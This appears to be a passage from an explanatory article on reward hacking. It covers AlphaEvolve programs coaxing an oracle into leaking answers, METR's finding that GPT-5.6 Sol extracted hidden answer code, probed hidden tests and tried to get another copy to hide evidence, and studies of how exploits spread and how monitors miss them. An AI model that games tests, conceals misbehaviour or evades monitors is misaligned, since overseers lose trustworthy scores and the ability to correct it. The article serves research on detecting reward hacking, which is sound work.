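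At first, AlphaEvolve's programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later they phrased the question so that the oracle sometimes included the function in its reply. The best programs then differed in how quickly they got it to do this. The trick used 10 units to get an answer worth 1,000. Scoring a single program took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so the oracle was a cheap model, and the need for a fast test weakened the test here too.

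The researchers then limited the oracle to "yes" or "no" and treated any other reply as "yes". This limits how much information can leak, however the question is worded, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 functions. The cheap model still often answered wrongly, especially about complicated functions. The programs beat a version with no language model to question, but they were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

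### One model with three scores

Faulty tests also distort evaluations of finished models. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. The suite has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The main result of such a test is a 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

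METR (2026) defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but for this model it calculated the time horizon in three ways.

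| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest estimate is roughly the same as the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

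A simplified calculation shows how a scoring rule can matter so much. Suppose a model properly completes 90 percent of one-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds properly in 40 percent of attempts, cheats in 35 percent and fails in 25 percent. Assume that ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the success rate, falls by the same amount each time the task length doubles. The time horizon is the task length at which p is 50 percent and ln(p / (1 − p)) is zero.

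| Treatment of cheating | Success rate on 16-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 40% | about 10 hours |
| Discard | 62% | about 34 hours |
| Count as success | 75% | 256 hours |

When cheating counts as success, the model still succeeds more than half the time on the longest tasks. The task length at which it would succeed half the time is then longer than any task in the test, so the estimate comes from extending a shallow slope far past the data. Counting about a third of the attempts on long tasks differently multiplies the result by 25. METR's actual numbers are messier. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

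Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks properly. Counting it as success mixes the ability to beat the test with the ability to do the work. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, discarding removes mainly attempts it would have failed and inflates the estimate. Repeating the affected tasks in a repaired environment would measure the model's ability more directly, though a repair only closes known loopholes.

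The 11.3-hour and 71-hour estimates also depend on how well METR detects cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success in both. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can also influence how often a model cheats. A comparison of two models might therefore reflect their response to the wording as much as their programming skill.

A chart of time horizons by release date would show a very large jump at GPT-5.6 Sol if cheating counted as success. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. That conclusion is sensible, but OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, so they weren't a fully independent check. The trend is also weak evidence against a jump, because it would count equally against a jump that was real.

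METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly. OpenAI had monitored its internal use of the model, told METR about incidents, and avoided training against the model's written reasoning, which could have taught it to hide its intentions. METR argues that because these practices exposed cheating, they would probably expose more dangerous tendencies too. This inference is weaker for behaviour that a model conceals, and the incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. Ruling that out would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-release evaluations don't provide.

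## Why scores jump and whether warning signs can be measured

METR could count how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated because it checked each attempt for cheating. In most earlier cases, nobody counted how often the exploit was triggered during training, and the score rose without any recorded warning. Simple arithmetic shows why a score can stay flat for most of a run and then climb within a few updates.

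### How long the first trigger takes

Suppose each rollout triggers an exploit with probability q, and the algorithm plays N rollouts per update. If qN is small, it is roughly the chance that an update contains a trigger, so the first trigger takes on average about

1 / (qN) updates

The evolution strategy that found the Q\*bert bug played 798 rollouts per update. If a bug turned up once in 10 million rollouts, the strategy would need about 12,500 updates to find it. Until then the exploit can't affect any score, so no analysis of the scores could detect it.

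The wait varies widely by chance. With the same q and N, one run in twenty would find the exploit within about 640 updates, and one in twenty would still not have found it after 37,500. If a run has gone 10,000 updates without a trigger, its expected remaining wait is the same as it was at the start.

A clean record therefore gives only limited reassurance. If an exploit hasn't occurred in n rollouts, its probability per rollout, q, is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. After ten million clean rollouts, q could still be as high as 3 in 10 million, and at that rate the next 100 million rollouts would trigger the exploit about 30 times.

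In practice q changes as the policy learns, because it is the chance of reaching the flaw's location multiplied by the chance of triggering the flaw there. In Q\*bert, the agent had to finish the first level before it could trigger the bug. If training raised the chance of finishing that level from 1 percent to 50 percent and changed nothing else, the expected wait would be one-fiftieth as long. Ordinary progress can thus make a flaw easier to reach, but nearly every successful run makes such progress, so treating it as a warning sign would produce mostly false alarms.

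The starting policy also affects how quickly a model learns to exploit its environment. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, reports that Qwen language models learned to exploit coding tests very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits.

### How a rare exploit takes over

The spread of an exploit is easier to predict than its discovery. Suppose that in an evolutionary run, the ratio of individuals with the exploit to those without it doubles every generation. If one individual in a population of 800 has the exploit at first, about 4 percent have it after five generations and more than half have it after ten.

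The exploit can also die out before it takes over the population. If each individual that has it leaves a Poisson-distributed number of copies with a mean of two, a single individual's line dies out about one time in five. A log would then show that the exploit was found but did not take over.

Reinforcement learning can take much longer. Consider a policy with two choices, ordinary behaviour and the exploit, and one adjustable number θ that sets the chance p of choosing the exploit:

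p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

This is a two-choice softmax, a common way for a network to turn scores into probabilities. If the exploit returns G more than ordinary behaviour, the average return is the ordinary return plus pG. That average rises with θ at a rate of Gp(1 − p), so an algorithm that follows the exact gradient with learning rate a adds

aGp(1 − p)

to θ at each update. The trigger rate p in turn rises with θ at a rate of p(1 − p), so at each update it grows by about

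aGp²(1 − p)²

An algorithm learns a rare exploit slowly because the exploit appears in only a fraction p of rollouts and because a small update barely changes the probability of an unlikely choice. When p is small, halving it cuts the rate at which p grows to about a quarter.

Integrating this growth rate gives the time between any two trigger rates. It is the difference between the values of

[1/(1 − p) − 1/p + 2 ln(p/(1 − p))] / (aG)

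at the end and at the start. If aG is 1, an exploit that begins with a trigger rate of 0.1 percent takes about 1,013 updates to reach 50 percent.

| Rise in trigger rate | Updates | Share of the total time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 | 89% |
| 1% to 10% | 95 | 9% |
| 10% to 50% | 13 | 1% |

The same learning equation produces both the long flat stretch and the steep rise at the end, so the jump doesn't come from a sudden change in how the policy learns.

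Real algorithms estimate the gradient from a batch of rollouts, which makes the early stage more erratic. If each rollout has a 0.1 percent chance of triggering the exploit, about 90 percent of batches of 100 rollouts contain no trigger and so give the policy no direct information about the exploit.

### When the average score hides the exploit

How early an observer can detect the exploit from the mean return depends on how large G is relative to the ordinary variation in returns. If ordinary returns have standard deviation s, the average of 100 rollouts has a standard error of about s/10. Suppose the observer notices a rise once it reaches three times that error, or 0.3s. The exploit raises the mean by pG, so the observer notices it when p reaches 0.3s/G.

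| Extra return from the exploit | Trigger rate when the mean looks unusual | Updates left before 50%, with aG = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| s | 30% | 4 |
| 3s | 10% | 13 |
| 30s | 1% | 108 |
| 300s | 0.1% | 1,013 |

A log of exploit triggers would be far better at catching the smaller exploits, because it records a trigger however little the exploit adds to the score. This works only if somebody can recognise the behaviour.

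Logging the highest return in each batch avoids that problem, but only for exploits that add a lot to the return. If ordinary returns follow a normal distribution, the highest of 798 is typically a little over 3 standard deviations (3s) above the mean. An exploit worth 30s would therefore stand out the first time it was triggered, while one worth s could be mistaken for a good ordinary rollout.

The spread of returns also rises noticeably before the mean does, as the Q\*bert scores suggested. An exploit that scores 30 standard deviations above the mean, with a trigger rate of 0.1 percent, raises the mean by only 0.03 standard deviations but nearly doubles the variance. Occasional legitimate successes, like those in Breakout, have the same effect.

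False alarms also accumulate over a long wait. If normally distributed noise is the only source of variation, about one mean in 740 is at least three standard errors above its expected value. An observer who checked the mean at every update would see about 17 such rises during a 12,500-update wait for discovery. Real learning also raises the mean, which adds many more false alarms.

When a correct test exists, the gap between the training score and the correct score is a better signal, because ordinary improvement raises both scores. The Doom agent's gap is an example. Noise can still hide a small gap, so the gap helps most after the trigger rate has begun to climb.

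### Planted exploits with known trigger rates

Researchers can test this model by planting an exploit and counting how often it is triggered. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post from a company that offers tools for training AI models, describes rewarding a small language model for using a particular word without telling it about the reward. One prompt asked for a story about an ancient forest. The researchers used a separate run for each word. They measured how often the word appeared before training and how many updates it took to appear in half the stories.

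The last two columns below are calculations from the two-choice model, not Prime Intellect's figures. Both are set to match the observed time for "forgotten", so only the other rows test them.

| Word | Share of stories before training | Updates to reach 50% | Exact gradient | Rescaled rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 47 | 27 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 147 | 51 |
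| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 220 | 63 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at 100) | 421 | 87 |

The model gets the direction right, but exact gradient ascent overestimates the wait for rare words several times over. One possible reason is that many training programs divide rewards by their spread within a batch. A reward of G that a share p of rollouts collects has a spread of G√(p(1 − p)), which is small when the exploit is rare, so dividing by it magnifies rare successes. The trigger rate then grows by

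a(p(1 − p))^1.5

per update. The time to reach 50 percent becomes roughly proportional to 1/√p instead of 1/p, which fits the measurements much better. The post does not say whether its trainer rescales rewards like this, so the fit is only suggestive.

The starting shares are also uncertain. They all match whole-number counts out of 640 stories, which suggests that "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. One appearance in 640 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.004 to 0.9 percent, a range too wide to predict the time to takeover, even for an exploit the researchers planted themselves.

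Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe, and that rarer ones just take over more slowly. But its evidence covers only words that appeared at least once in the initial sample, in a run of 100 updates. An exploit a million times rarer could take longer to discover than any realistic training run lasts.

In another set of runs, the hidden word was "silver" and the prompts set explicit rules, such as avoiding commas or writing exactly five sentences. The researchers varied how hard it was to score well on these rules. When the model had to satisfy every rule at once, its score on the rules stayed near zero and "silver" reached 50 percent in 38 updates. With seven rules and partial credit, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.9 and "silver" took 77 updates to reach 50 percent. The hidden reward seems to have more influence on training when the model has little left to gain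 from the intended task.

A plateau in the visible score therefore suggests that a run is vulnerable to an exploit, but doesn't reliably predict one. "Silver" also took over while the visible score was still improving, and the Atari agents often reached plateaus with no apparent exploit.

The researchers also tracked the variance of the hidden reward, which peaked within two updates of the point where "silver" reached half the responses and stayed above that level. The peak falls there because a yes-or-no reward given with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at 50 percent. It therefore comes too late to serve as a warning. The variance climbs over the preceding 20 updates or so, but so does the frequency of the word, which is easier to read.

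A change in the rest of the text can be a warning sign even when the hidden word is unknown. When the model learned to use "Tuesday", nine other tracked words changed in frequency by more than 5 percentage points, apparently because it was writing a different kind of story. Learning to use "copper" caused almost no such change, since the word fits easily into a forest story. This sign would miss the exploits that blend in best, and it could give false alarms because training for a legitimate goal can also change a model's vocabulary.

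### Forecasting takeover from other runs

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict the time of takeover before a run starts. They recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding problems, with more than 19 million rollouts. In most runs, the model was told that run_tests() would evaluate its solution but was never shown that function. It could write its own version, which the grader would then run. A false pass earned the same reward as a correct solution, so a rising reward could mean that the model was learning either to program or to cheat.

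Onset here means the first update at which at least half the rollouts used the exploit. A higher initial trigger rate did not always lead to an earlier onset. With the same starting model, changing the number of rollouts, the learning rate or the order of the problems could still change the timing. More rollouts per problem could make the onset earlier, as the formula for discovery predicts. Putting easy problems first led to an earlier onset than many other orders, perhaps because correct answers became too rare to compete with the exploit once the difficult problems arrived.

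The SimHack program simulates training without running the language model. For each problem, it keeps the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and anything else. It draws simulated rollouts from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities using effects learned from real runs. An exploit on one problem can raise the chance of exploits on others, an effect the two-choice model leaves out.

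Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to 10 runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the median onset in eight different training set-ups for a model with 4 billion. The predictions were off by 11.3 percent on average, compared with 23.5 percent when they used five real runs of each set-up to predict the median of five others. For one set-up, the error from real runs was 44.5 percent, so a prediction based on five complete runs can still be badly wrong about the next five.

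One set-up contributed an error of zero to both averages, probably because its runs never reached the onset and the researchers used the final update instead. Without that set-up, the averages would be 12.9 and 26.9 percent.

Deng and colleagues used the forecasts to choose four problem orders that, in real training, delayed the onset by 96.6 percent on average compared with four standard orders. But SimHack can't predict an unknown exploit, because it needs earlier runs in which a detector has already labelled the exploit. The test also measured only the timing of takeovers, not whether they would happen, so it provides little evidence about false alarms.

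### Looking for flaws by playing the game

Game developers had begun using agents to find flaws on purpose before most of this work on language models. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) built small test maps at the game company Electronic Arts. In one map, they removed a wall's collision mesh, the invisible shape that stops players from walking through it. Agents earned reward for moving towards a goal and lost the same amount for moving away.

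The researchers mapped where the agents went after 5 million steps, after 30 million and at the end of training. Early on, the agents spread evenly over the game map. By the end, they followed a nearly optimal path through the missing wall. A scripted agent that followed the game's standard navigation routes never used the shortcut.

The agents took 70.8 million frames to reach half the maximum reward but only 17.4 million more to reach 80 percent. On the two larger maps, going from half to 80 percent took more than 100 million frames. The shortcut may partly explain the faster improvement, but the maps differed in other ways, and the paper doesn't report when an agent first passed through the wall.

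Like the box and ramp statistics from hide-and-seek, these maps track behaviour instead of score. A cluster of positions inside a solid wall would be strong evidence of an exploit, but a new region on the map is not enough by itself. In another test, the agents reached one goal only at the end of training, by jumping along two thin ledges. The designers had intended that goal, yet it appeared on the map as suddenly as a shortcut might.

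Bergdahl and colleagues also planted five areas where an agent would get stuck, then marked the places where rollouts ran out of time. All five areas were easy to pick out by eye. In a harder game, the same marks would probably also appear where an agent hadn't learned the route yet.

Tufano, Aghajani and colleagues (2022), in *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games*, introduced RELINE, a system that gives an agent the usual reward for playing well plus a bonus for finding places where the game slows down. They first tested it on bugs planted in CartPole, in which the player balances a pole on a cart, and in Ms. Pac-Man. After training, each agent played 1,000 games, and the team repeated the procedure ten times.

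| Average number of games, out of 1,000, in which the agent found | RELINE | Agent trained only to play | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 2 bugs in CartPole | 965 | 715 | 12 |
| Both bugs in CartPole | 102 | 5 | 0 |
| At least one of 4 bugs in Ms. Pac-Man | 971 | 700 | 24 |
| All 4 bugs in Ms. Pac-Man | 879 | 25 | 1 |

In effect, RELINE deliberately raises q, so a flaw that ordinary training would rarely reach turns up early. But the planted bugs were easy to find. They didn't slow the games. Instead, the researchers gave the agent 50 points for entering certain places and counted each visit as a discovery. This shows that an agent can learn to reach a known place, but not that it can find an unknown fault.

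A more realistic test used the racing game SuperTuxKart with no planted bugs. Tufano and colleagues ran 300 games with an agent trained only to race and recorded 48,825 measurements of how long the game took to draw four frames. They set a threshold at five standard deviations above the mean, then raised it slightly, to 18.36 milliseconds, because training itself slowed the computer. They counted a place as slow only if the drawing time there exceeded the threshold on more than half the visits.

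RELINE found 173 slow places, against 33 for the racing agent and 90 for a random one. At the median slow place, the threshold was exceeded on 99 percent of RELINE's visits, 94 percent of the racing agent's and 76 percent of the random agent's. To check whether the timings were noise, the researchers replayed the same actions 300 times. Timings from different replays had a median correlation of 0.91, so most slow places were reproducible.

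But even a reproducible anomaly may not matter to a player. The threshold corresponds to about 218 frames per second, far more than anyone needs, though the team used powerful hardware and the lowest graphics settings. Searching for exploits would also require running a second agent. RELINE trained for about 30 hours, compared with 3 for the racing agent.

### Sharp changes between policies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied jumps in a different quantity. They trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulators, covering road traffic, a COVID epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. For each flawed reward they defined a true reward, which the agents never trained on. They varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

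Five of the nine flawed rewards led to lower true reward in more capable agents, and in four of those cases the drop was sharp. Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes phase transitions. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway and was rewarded for high average speed instead of short journeys. Small networks slowed the other cars a little to let theirs in. Networks above a certain size kept their own cars waiting on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway moved faster while the waiting cars made no progress.

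Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating a trend can't catch every case of reward hacking. However, their evidence comes from comparing networks of different sizes, each trained separately, so a sharp drop from one size to the next doesn't show that any single policy's score jumped during training. Only one experiment varied the number of training steps. It used Riverraid with a reward that penalised jerky movement too lightly, and the true reward rose along with the flawed one at first but later fell. The same flawed reward had apparently caused no harm when they varied network size.

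Pan and colleagues then tested whether a detector could identify bad policies without seeing the true reward. They gave it a trusted policy, one that people had found acceptable, and measured how differently an unknown policy would act in the same situations. The detectors used either the average or the range of these differences over a rollout. They reported AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, which would be 50 percent for guessing.

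| Task | Policies, of which bad | Average difference (Jensen-Shannon) | Average difference (Hellinger) | Range of differences (Hellinger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10, of which 7 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, measured in one area | 16, of which 9 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed for journey time | 23, of which 7 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
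| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12, of which 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 13, of which 6 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task, and no one could know in advance which detector would suit a new task. The samples were also very small. The first task has only three acceptable policies, which gives 21 pairs of one bad and one acceptable policy, so ranking a single pair differently changes the score by almost 5 points.

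The study's other measure was the F-1 score, which combines the share of flagged policies that are bad with the share of bad policies that the detector flags. On the first task, all three detectors reached 0.824 at their best threshold. Flagging all ten policies, including the three acceptable ones, gives the same score (2 × 7 / (10 + 7) ≈ 0.824). On the COVID task, the best detector reached 0.923, compared with 0.632 for flagging everything.

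The false alarms come from the method, which measures distance from a trusted policy. That policy had only moderate performance, so a policy that drives better will also act differently from it. The distance doesn't show whether the difference is an improvement.

Pan and colleagues also never tested the detectors on a simulator error. Some Riverraid agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued. The agents were rewarded for surviving as long as possible with little shooting, so the stationary plane scored very well. Pan and colleagues mention the bug in passing, but their detection benchmark covers only traffic and COVID.

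### Signals from inside a language model

Newer methods monitor language models during training. One simple measure is KL divergence, which tracks how far a policy's choices have moved from those of the original model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that this is not enough because a policy can adopt a rare trick without changing the overall measure much. For example, raising the probability of one exploit from 0.1 to 5 percent adds only about 0.15 to the KL divergence of a whole response. Ordinary changes in wording could easily add more, since a response may be hundreds of words long.

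The survey describes an alternative, the Cluster Separation Index, for training in which a network called a reward model scores responses. The index flags responses whose representations inside the reward model are far from those of the responses used to build it. It has no obvious counterpart where a test program computes the reward, as in most of the coding cases.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming problems checked by a test program with three known loopholes. One loophole let a model return an object that compared as equal to any correct answer. At intervals during training, they showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Two other language models graded its answers. The probe score was the share of solutions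 for which all three answers got high marks.

In their main experiment, the probe score passed 0.35 around update 124, and the trigger rate settled above 25 percent around update 164. The 40-update lead depends partly on these thresholds, though Beigi and colleagues report that the probe score also rose first with nearby values. A comparison of training checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, is more persuasive because it shows that the probe gave information that the current trigger rate did not. Among checkpoints that used the exploits in under 5 percent of rollouts, the trigger rate 20 updates later was about 5 percent where the probe score had been low and 37 percent where it had been high.

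All of these checkpoints came before a takeover, so the comparison can't show how often a high probe score is not followed by one. A separate experiment partly fills this gap. Around update 180, when the trigger rate was near 40 percent, Beigi and colleagues switched one copy of the model to a reward from the complete, correct tests. Its trigger rate fell to 6 percent within 20 updates and later to 3 percent, but its probe score stayed near 0.73. In another copy, they closed all three loopholes, and the probe score again stayed at 0.73. An alarm set at 0.35 would have stayed on for both copies, although cheating could no longer earn either one extra reward.

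The probe seems to measure whether a model has learned how to cheat, not whether it is about to. Having learned how, a model can resume cheating faster. Once the loopholes came back, the copy trained on correct tests returned to a 25 percent trigger rate in 22 updates, compared with 164 the first time. Predicting cheating from the probe score also requires knowing whether the current tests have a loophole.

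Beigi and colleagues also found directions in the network's internal activity that correspond to the three kinds of answer. Signals along these directions appeared slightly earlier than the probe answers, at about updates 22, 43 and 96. But they calculated the directions from the model at update 200, after the exploit had taken over, so nobody could have used them at update 96 unless directions from one run also work in another, which they did not test.

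### Estimating exploits before they appear

In a follow-up to its earlier project, EleutherAI tried to measure q while it was still too small to observe. It used importance sampling, which makes a rare event common and then corrects the estimate to account for the change. The researchers forced the model to begin its reasoning with an opening that tends to lead to an exploit and recorded how often the exploit followed. They then multiplied that rate by the probability that the model would write the opening unprompted, divided by the probability of drawing it in the experiment. For example, if this ratio is 1 in a million and the opening leads to an exploit half the time, it contributes 1 in 2 million to the estimate.

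The team saved 15 checkpoints of a 20-billion-parameter model during supervised training, in which it imitated cheating solutions to coding problems instead of learning from reward. The tests used kinds of exploit that these examples didn't include. To get natural-sounding openings, the team trained a copy of the model on cheating solutions without any reasoning and then let it reason. The copy's reasoning often led towards exploits but resembled the original model's in style.

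The method failed to measure q early in training. At the first checkpoint it missed the openings that mattered most and estimated q at 3 in a billion, when the actual rate was about 3 in 10,000. By the 76th training step the estimate was 1.4, which is impossible for a probability, and the actual rate was 0.35.

The trend in the estimates was more useful. Using only the earliest checkpoints, EleutherAI tried to predict which kinds of exploit would later exceed a 10 percent trigger rate. The AUC, the same measure as Pan and colleagues' AUROC, was 0.90 with the first cutoff and a perfect 1.00 with a slightly later one. The exploit took off in six of the 16 test cases. Eight of the other ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, which made them easy to tell apart from the six. EleutherAI calls the task unrealistically easy and draws no confident conclusion. The perfect score therefore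 gives almost no information about false alarms in runs where an exploit is a real possibility but doesn't take off.

The early estimates seem to have been too low because many early exploits showed no stated intent to cheat. At one early checkpoint, 62.5 percent of 56 exploits came from reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". At a later checkpoint with 192 exploits, the share was 16.7 percent. EleutherAI describes the early exploits as looking accidental and the later ones as deliberate. Beigi and colleagues found a similar shift: the model's reasoning described 82 percent of the cheating solutions as correct at update 40, but only 14 percent by update 200. A monitor that searches a model's reasoning for signs of intent would therefore miss most exploits early on, when a warning would be most useful.

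### When the detector becomes part of the environment

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, applied automatic detectors for six kinds of reward hacking to 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments, including Atari games and MuJoCo robots. Their countermeasures reduced hacking by up to 54.6 percent in controlled conditions. They expect a smaller reduction in practice, partly because of false alarms, drift and adaptation by the agent. Drift is a particular problem during training because normal behaviour changes as the policy improves, so a threshold based on early rollouts may later flag ordinary skill as hacking.

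Adaptation becomes a problem if the detector's verdict affects the reward, because training can then favour behaviour that the detector misses. The detector can be as exploitable as the simulator. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) accounts for this in its definition of a failed run. A run fails if exploits outnumber correct answers or if the share of correct answers drops below half that of the original model. The paper treats such a drop as a way of exploiting the monitor. It evaluates each countermeasure by the share of failed runs across several random starts, since the exploit can emerge earlier in one run than in another.

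Keeping the detector out of the reward avoids that incentive, but then someone has to act on its alarms. If discovery takes 12,500 updates, a false-alarm rate of one per 1,000 updates would produce about 12 false alarms before the first real one. Replaying the flagged rollouts in a corrected environment, if one exists, could rule out many of these false alarms with little effort.
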